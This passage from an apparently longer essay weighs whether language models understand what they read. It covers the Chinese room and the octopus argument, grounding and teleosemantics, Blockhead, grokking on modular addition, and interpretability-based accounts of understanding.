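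Even if the model found the proof by trial and error, something had to direct the search towards steps that were likely to work. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ sequences of just ten tokens, which is too many to search by blind guessing. Lean can report mistakes while a model is working, and the finished code doesn't show how many attempts failed. Alpöge may also have supplied some of the direction, so the proof is not evidence about Claude alone.

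Sceptics can still make the weaker claim that models recombine methods learned from human proofs. That may well be true, but human mathematicians also build on known methods. If pattern matching includes choosing methods for an unsolved problem and combining them into a proof without gaps, then calling something pattern matching is no longer a reason to deny that it is understanding.

Mathematicians also expect someone who understands a proof to be able to explain it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code is almost unreadable and came without a plain-language explanation. This is weak evidence that Claude doesn't understand the proof, because Alpöge chose to publish only the code and has said that most of it is probably unnecessary.

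### From theorems to stories

Every term in a Lean theorem has an exact definition, and no step in the proof may depend on unwritten common knowledge. Stories depend on such knowledge all the time. Claude's mistake about Adu and the flower, for example, came from missing something the text never states. A system could be excellent at deriving what follows from explicit statements and still be poor at noticing what a writer has left out.

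Lean also handles some of the tracking and checking that a reader has to do alone. The code records what the model has already proved, and the checker rejects any step that depends on something missing. When CodeLlama-13B loses track of a second pill because someone removed the first, no checker flags the mistake.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything "you can definitely test". Some kinds of reading are testable in this sense, because a program can generate any number of stories about boxes and calculate the right answers. Many questions about ordinary stories, such as why a character stayed silent, cannot be checked this way, and good readers may disagree about them. Success in mathematics is therefore a better reason to expect progress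 on questions about boxes than on questions about a character's motives.

The successes and failures also come from different models. The potemkin results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and most of the work on how models track objects used even weaker ones. Neither these failures nor the Riemann proof can show how well the model behind the proof reads. To find out, researchers would have to test that model on stories with two identical pills or a flower in plain view.

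## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Some philosophers and linguists would deny that a model understood a story even if it answered every question about it correctly. They argue that a system that has only handled words cannot know what the words are about. In a 2022 survey of researchers, 51 per cent thought that language models could truly understand language if they had enough data. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have shifted since.

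### The Chinese room

The most famous sceptical argument is much older than GPT models. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's programs could draw the same kind of conclusion. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story.

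Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. The rulebook tells him which characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about an English story equally well. He understands the English story but none of the Chinese one, even though he does everything with the Chinese that a computer following the same rules would do.

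The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the general argument that Searle drew from this in 1984:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, which means that they handle symbols by their form alone.
2. Human minds have semantics, which means that their thoughts have content.
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics and is not enough to produce it.

It follows that no program is enough, by itself, to produce a mind. Searle used the room to support the premise that syntax is not enough for meaning. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. But he held that understanding depends on the brain's physical powers, just as lactation depends on a particular chemistry. In his view, a computer simulation of understanding doesn't understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

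Searle could also run a GPT model in his room by doing its arithmetic on paper, and he would still not know what the tokens he produced meant. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion parameters, each in roughly one multiplication and one addition. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 300 years to produce a token.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Defenders of the systems reply accept that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system does, including him, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a certain word refers to hamburgers. He also thought the reply would force us to say that stomachs understand, because a stomach can be described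 as running a program too.

Searle's answer assumes that he would notice if something in him understood Chinese. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if we can't solve them ourselves. David Cole points out that if someone outside asked in Chinese "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply would not describe Searle's breakfast. Searle's memories and beliefs play no part in the Chinese answers, so if anyone understands Chinese, it is not Searle. These objections show that Searle's failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence that the system doesn't understand it, though they don't prove that it does.

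Other critics distrust the intuition behind the thought experiment. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker uses the example to argue that Searle has merely slowed the process down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. Tim Maudlin had already argued in 1989 that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking.

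Proponents of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what words mean, but propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have causal connections to things. Searle imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he knows none of this and just has more symbols to process. Jerry Fodor objected that Searle's example has the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, which doesn't show that there is no right kind. But nobody knew what the right kind was, and philosophers are still trying to work it out for language models.

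David Chalmers replies to the premise that programs are purely syntactic by comparing a program to a recipe. A recipe is a string of symbols, and symbols aren't crumbly, but anyone who follows it can produce a crumbly cake. Similarly, a running program is a physical process with effects that the written program lacks. This weakens the general argument but doesn't show that understanding is one of those effects.

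### The octopus

Searle took it for granted that a program could give perfect answers. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text would not even get that far. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation

$$M\subseteq E\times I .$$

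This is a set of pairs $(e,i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use $e$ to get across. To understand an expression is to work out $i$ from $e$. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, so meaning connects language to something outside it. Their argument then has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
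2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not reveal the relation.

Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on text alone cannot learn meaning. To support this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

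The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to reply this way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here. They gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

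This argument has turned out to be a poor prediction of what models can do. Current models can give sensible advice about bears and solve much harder problems. Some of this ability may come from training on more than text, which the argument does not cover. But Bender and Koller also claimed that without meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, rather like Ned Block's imaginary machine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need a memorised reply to count the legs of a web-spinning animal, because it computed "spider" as an intermediate step.

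The claim about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction, because an octopus that gave A excellent advice might still not know what a bear is. Bender and Koller discuss a similar possibility for translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translations to connect them. They admit that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they add that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be explained in this way, no test of a model's answers could count against their claim.

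### Stochastic parrots

Bender and Gebru (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave sceptics the slogan "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data, based on how likely they are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning". They claim that no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's mind lies behind the text. In their view, it seems coherent because people expect text to come from someone who means something by it, just as A makes sense of the octopus's compliment.

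"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses many risks, including that people may trust a fluent text that is wrong. It gives the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. A program translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and the police arrested him.

Bender and Gebru argue that language models can't have a model of the world or of a reader's mind because their training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But Othello-GPT learned to keep track of the board from lists of moves alone, so the conclusion doesn't follow for a model of the world, and Bender and Gebru's word "haphazardly" describes such networks poorly. Experiments on board games can't show whether a model ever intends to communicate anything. Bender and Gebru are right, though, that readers supply some of the coherence they find in a text.

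### Meaning as relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning lies largely in relations among concepts, and they reject the premise that it is a relation to something outside language. Someone who knows that an uncle is a parent's brother, and what follows from that, understands the word "uncle" without having to point at one. The word "unicorn" has a meaning even though there are no unicorns to point at. If this is right, text is a good source of meaning, because the way people use words reflects how their concepts are related. The swap of "France" for "China" in Sonnet 4.5 is the sort of evidence that would support this view, since a single change altered several related answers together.

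*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) defends a related view. Inferentialists explain the meaning of a sentence by what it follows from and what follows from it. They treat truth and reference as parts of our practice of giving and asking for reasons, so a model doesn't need a separate connection to the world to take part. But the paper points out that a text-only model has contact with the world only through the people who provide its training data and feedback, and they can easily distort the truth.

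Explaining meaning entirely by relations among words has a problem. In a mirror image of our world, most people would use what we would call their left hand but call it their "right" hand. They would write the same sentences as we do, so the relations among words would be the same, but "right" would refer to the opposite side. Something other than those relations must determine which side the word refers to.

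The same problem affects the internal maps that researchers have found in models. Even a perfect internal map of Manhattan would fit an exact copy of its streets elsewhere just as well. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match in structure is not enough to make a model's internal states about real things. But it leaves open a real possibility that models trained on text represent the world, if the match plays the right role in how they work.

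### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen dispute the premise that training data contain only form. As Rhee (2026) summarises their position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the words in those texts come with a long history of people using them to refer to things. We can refer to Napoleon without having met him because our use of the name goes back, through books and other speakers, to people who did. Reference depends on the speaker's place in a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's texts may have such a place too. This would also solve the problem of the mirror world, because a model trained on our texts would inherit our meaning of "right".

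Inherited reference is not enough for comprehension, though. A photocopied biography contains the name "Napoleon" with all its history but understands nothing. Rhee thinks that such accounts leave out what the model does with the words it inherits. We judge that other people are referring to Paris by observing whether they can accept corrections, explain how it relates to other things, return to it later in a conversation and distinguish it from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls the pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses behind this ability a referential profile.

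People build these profiles partly from perception and memory. According to Rhee, a model can have only a derivative kind of reference, through a chain of causes. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes what they write, and training turns patterns in that writing into parameters and hidden states. Rhee cites features for particular people and places as indirect evidence. This kind of reference would give a model much more than a photocopy has, because the profile affects the model's answers. Rhee does not claim that it amounts to human reference or understanding.

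### What training selects for

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that models' activations represent the world, partly because probes can read facts about the world from them. But carrying information is too weak a criterion for representation. Even an untrained GPT model would meet it, because its activations identify the text and so carry whatever information about the world the text does.

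Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière therefore add a condition from teleosemantics, a theory that explains representation by what something is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that an internal state carry information about something in the world, and that a process of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. A state with this function can also be wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump.

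Coelho Mollo and Millière challenge the premise that a system that receives only linguistic form cannot connect it to the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes how models might make this connection through texts alone, as people do with many of the things they talk about. It is harder to show that training gives a model's states functions that concern the world and not just the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that human feedback can give them such functions when it rewards answers that fit the facts, and that a model may also acquire them temporarily from its prompt.

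The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies the same theory and reaches a less favourable conclusion. Training on text selects for accurate predictions of the next token, so a model's states represent which words tend to occur together. Later training redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in ratings of answers. For example, if raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". But the paper doesn't conclude that models lack understanding, because it argues that understanding doesn't require states that represent the world.

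The choice between these accounts depends partly on how one describes what training selected. Othello-GPT's training rewarded only correct predictions of moves, but the model made those predictions by keeping track of the board. One could say that its states have the function of tracking the board, or only of tracking which moves tend to follow which. Philosophers have the same dispute about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things. The Sydney example is a bigger problem for the idea that human feedback connects models to the world, because the raters' beliefs in that example differ from the facts and training follows the beliefs.

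### Images, feedback and action

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. They don't think adding pictures is always enough. In another thought experiment, a model learns from English texts and a large collection of photographs, but nothing connects the two. It then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, which they think it could not have learned to do. But Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from photographs with captions, which link words to what the pictures show, or from conversations that include signs of whether a speaker was understood.

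Interaction may matter more than exposure, at least for children. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it, even though they can see what is happening on the screen. Infants learning English can learn to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. These findings are weaker evidence about models than about children, because models learn by a different method and from far more language than any child hears.

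Searle would not have accepted captioned images as an answer, since a computer receives an image as more numbers. The mirror-image world seems to support him, because a mirror-image camera there would produce exactly the same file as ours. But our mirror-image doubles would also receive the same nerve signals from their eyes as we do from ours. No input to a brain or a computer is enough by itself to show which world it came from. If that ruled out meaning, people's words would have none either. The source of the signals must therefore matter for people, and it is hard to see why it should not matter at all for a model.

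Models can now also act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt. A model that writes a program and runs it, for instance, can find out whether it works. Whether the program crashes doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so training on such results avoids the problem with Sydney and would select for states that track how programs behave. But running a program reveals nothing about hamburgers or bears. A model still learns about them mostly from what people have written, photographed or approved, unless it has a robot's sensors or some other way of checking for itself.

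## What inner structure would count as understanding

Even a model with a robot's sensors might produce its answers in a way that nobody would call understanding. The standard example is an imaginary machine, now usually called Blockhead, from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle record all those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could hold a perfectly sensible conversation, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers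 thought of every reply.

Block concludes that behaviour alone is not enough for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. Two systems could respond identically in every possible situation even though only one of them thinks, because they produce their responses differently. An intelligent machine still doesn't have to work like a person. Block would accept Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent, and excludes only certain processes, such as looking up every response.

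Block compares Blockhead to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring Jones's chess once we learn his method. The comparison is imperfect, because Jones would lose if he played only one grandmaster, while no further conversation would expose Blockhead. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that Blockhead lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. This objection is hard to reconcile with Block's assumption that every reply is one an intelligent person might give.

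No GPT model is large enough to be a Blockhead. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would require about $10^{1500}$ recorded strings, more than there are particles in the universe, while gpt-oss-120b has about $10^{11}$ parameters. A closer comparison is a hybrid that Block also mentions, which combines a smaller table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". To say whether a GPT model is more than such a hybrid, we need to know what kind of processing would be enough for understanding. Block suggests that this processing may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but doesn't go into detail.

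### Concepts and facts

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that to understand something is to see how its parts or aspects are connected. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, such as a name, a description and a picture. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, for instance that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of facts that change. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule from which they all follow. Consciousness is a separate matter, since a system might make all these connections without experiencing anything.

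Beckmann and Queloz hold that conceptual understanding requires a feature that responds consistently and specifically to one thing and affects what the model writes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet largely meets these conditions. Another feature they describe responds to words for eyes in several languages, the colon in the typed face ":)", and lines of code that draw eyes, which have little in common except their subject.

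A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that such a feature is *about* anything, because any network that predicts its data efficiently will have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the data. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the model relies on the feature to handle text about the bridge correctly, and that training can give the feature the function of representing the bridge. The dispute over grounding is partly about whether that function concerns the bridge or only text about it.

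Beckmann and Queloz's main example of state-of-the-world understanding is Othello-GPT, whose internal board changes with every move and affects which moves it predicts. In the version trained on championship games, the choice of move depended on squares all over the board, including some that didn't affect whether the move was legal. They take this as a sign that the model treats the board as a connected whole. That seems generous, because this version scored zero on the same-state test.

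Beckmann and Queloz also consider a harder objection. An expert could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands them. They answer that linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's internal state, that the layout of this internal board partly mirrors the real one, and that editing it changes the model's predictions. Those are good reasons to think that Othello-GPT represents the board, but they don't clearly distinguish it from the climate model. Simulated jet streams are easy to map too, and changing them would change the simulated weather. An accurate internal record that affects the output may therefore fall short of understanding.

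### Why a domino never falls

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that a world model falls short of understanding. By a world model they mean an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes and knocks over the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that test possible divisors one after another. If one of them divides 641, a wave of dominoes falls along one branch of the network, and if none does, the wave travels down another.

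Suppose someone asks why a certain domino in the divisor branch of the domino computer never falls. Someone with a perfect world model of the dominoes could answer that the domino's neighbours never fell, nor did theirs, and so on back to the start. That answer is true, but it omits the reason, which is that 641 is prime. The same reason would apply to a computer with a completely different arrangement of dominoes, as long as it tested for divisors correctly.

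Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about mathematics, where someone can check that each step of a proof is valid without seeing why the steps come in that order. A proof checker like Lean only checks that the steps are valid.

Gupta and Pruthi accept that AI models can understand things, but deny that having a world model is enough. One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that if a world model can contain any state, the theory that understanding consists in having one can never fail, and it explains nothing because the understanding is already in the states. This is a fair criticism of the general theory, but researchers can test whether a particular model has a state for primality and uses it, and the result could be negative.

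### From memorised sums to a rule

For Beckmann and Queloz, a model has principled understanding if it uses a compact procedure that gives the right answer to a whole class of questions, instead of storing each answer separately. This is supposed to provide what a record of states leaves out. Their main example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

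The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent. This late and sudden success on new cases is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. For a fixed whole number $k$, it turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into the angles $\alpha=2\pi k a/113$ and $\beta=2\pi k b/113$ on a circle, and combines the two rotations with a formula from school trigonometry:

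$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

A similar formula gives the sine. Because a full turn leads back to the starting point, the network never has to subtract 113. Leaving out the weight of each term, every possible answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\sum_{k}\cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113},\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\},$$

which is highest for the correct answer. Each $k$ stands for a circle on which the numbers wrap around $k$ times. One slow circle would not be precise enough. With $k=1$ alone, the correct answer to 55 + 71 would score 1, and the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998. With the network's five circles, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

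The network depends on this procedure. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also tested the network throughout training, both with only these frequencies and without them, and found that a gradual change preceded the sudden rise in accuracy.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
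|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 | It memorises the answers | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation procedure forms alongside the memorised answers | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

For a time, then, the network contained a general procedure that its answers to new questions did not reveal.

The switch depends on weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) cites an explanation by Varma and colleagues, according to which weight decay favours the general procedure because that procedure needs smaller parameters than memorisation to give its answers high scores. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, Nanda and colleagues' networks never switched. With enough training data, accuracy on old and new sums improved together, without a delay.

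Grokking shows that training on examples alone can replace stored answers with a rule, but it is less clear that the result is principled understanding. Hofstadter's domino computer also follows a general procedure, and few people would say that it understands prime numbers. Unlike the dominoes, which someone designed, the transformer learned its procedure through training, but it can't explain the procedure or use it for anything except sums modulo 113. A general procedure seems to be only part of understanding a principle.

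Using a procedure does not show that a system could find another one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both then receive reports about which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new environment. One builds a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. The two systems gave the same answer to every question about the old map, so no test on it could have revealed this difference. Wu accepts that using a map is a real cognitive achievement but wants separate evidence for the ability to make one. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish *crystallised* understanding, which a model acquired in training, from *fluid* understanding, which would allow it to discover a new principle while working on a problem.

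### Sound and crude mechanisms side by side

The modular addition network learned one procedure for its single task, but large language models usually combine several procedures. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits to get 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words like "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of "basketball" and lowers those of the alternatives.

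Sometimes a crude mechanism overrides a better one. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of models that have a mechanism for correctly processing an argument's logical form, but whose answers also depend on mechanisms that respond to its content. The premises "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" imply that some apples are institutions. The models accept this argument less readily than a valid one about apples and fruit, because its premises are absurd. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

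A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz also describe, partly separated these kinds of mechanism by distinguishing parameters that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised parameters made models worse at reciting texts and answering questions from memory, but left their logical reasoning and their ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt largely intact. This gives some support to the view that models read using general mechanisms, though those mechanisms may still be crude.

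In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury with new members every day. Each panel reads the notes that earlier panels left. Some jurors reason well, while others just count how often a name comes up in the evidence. The jury gives a single verdict, from which nobody can tell whose reasoning was decisive. A model may therefore answer correctly through poor mechanisms, or answer wrongly because they outweighed a sound one. GPT-4o's failed rhyme would fit this account if the model explains rhyme schemes with one set of mechanisms and writes lines with another, but nobody has shown that it does.

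Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands something if it has sound circuitry for it that reliably activates in the right cases and controls the output. By this standard, swapping "spider" for "ant" gave good evidence of understanding in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least for that question, because the intermediate concept controlled the answer. CodeLlama-13B's remove tag also controls answers, but it isn't sound because it doesn't record which box the object came from.

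Queloz and Beckmann argue that counting right answers doesn't remove the need for a concept of understanding. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. The doctor can't tell from a score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark whether to trust this particular diagnosis, and knowing which past cases are similar enough to compare would require knowing what the disease is. The doctor has to ask whether the model's answer reflects how the disease works or only superficial cues, which is a question about understanding even if the doctor avoids the word. The argument is convincing, but the question is still hard to answer because a doctor can't inspect the circuitry of a commercial model.

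*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets an easier standard. A system understands a property of something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to that thing, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but calls their understanding "fractured" because it connects different facts only weakly. Queloz and Beckmann object to the word because having several mechanisms for one task can make a model more accurate and robust.

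Some of this disagreement comes from asking whether AI in general understands language in general. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 paper by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, recommends treating understanding as a relation between a particular system and a particular target. Although the paper defends no single account of that relation, this approach makes it easier to say, for example, that a model understands where an object was put but not which of two identical objects was taken away.

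### Whether people meet these standards

We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do, without examining their brains. Queloz and Beckmann think this works because the relevant abilities usually go together in people. Someone who can explain a diagnosis can usually also say what would happen if the patient stopped taking the medicine. The potemkin tests suggest that one ability is weaker evidence of another in a language model than it is in a person.

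People also mix careful reasoning with shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that humans, unlike models, can notice and override a shortcut, and that they try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. This describes a scientist at work better than someone reading a novel. Readers who conclude that Anna dressed the baby, for example, often don't correct themselves, even with the sentence in front of them.

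Gupta and Pruthi set an even more demanding standard for understanding a physical theory. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they require knowing what problem the theory was meant to solve. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, for example, electrons jump between fixed orbits. By this standard, someone who can picture that doesn't understand the model unless they also know that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Many people who learned the model at school would not meet the standard.

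Block considered what to say if people turned out to work like Blockhead. He was unsure, but thought that if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in people, we would have to call Blockhead intelligent too. Similar reasoning limits how demanding a standard of understanding for models can be. If most human readers failed the standard, it would make more sense to drop it than to conclude that people don't understand what they read.
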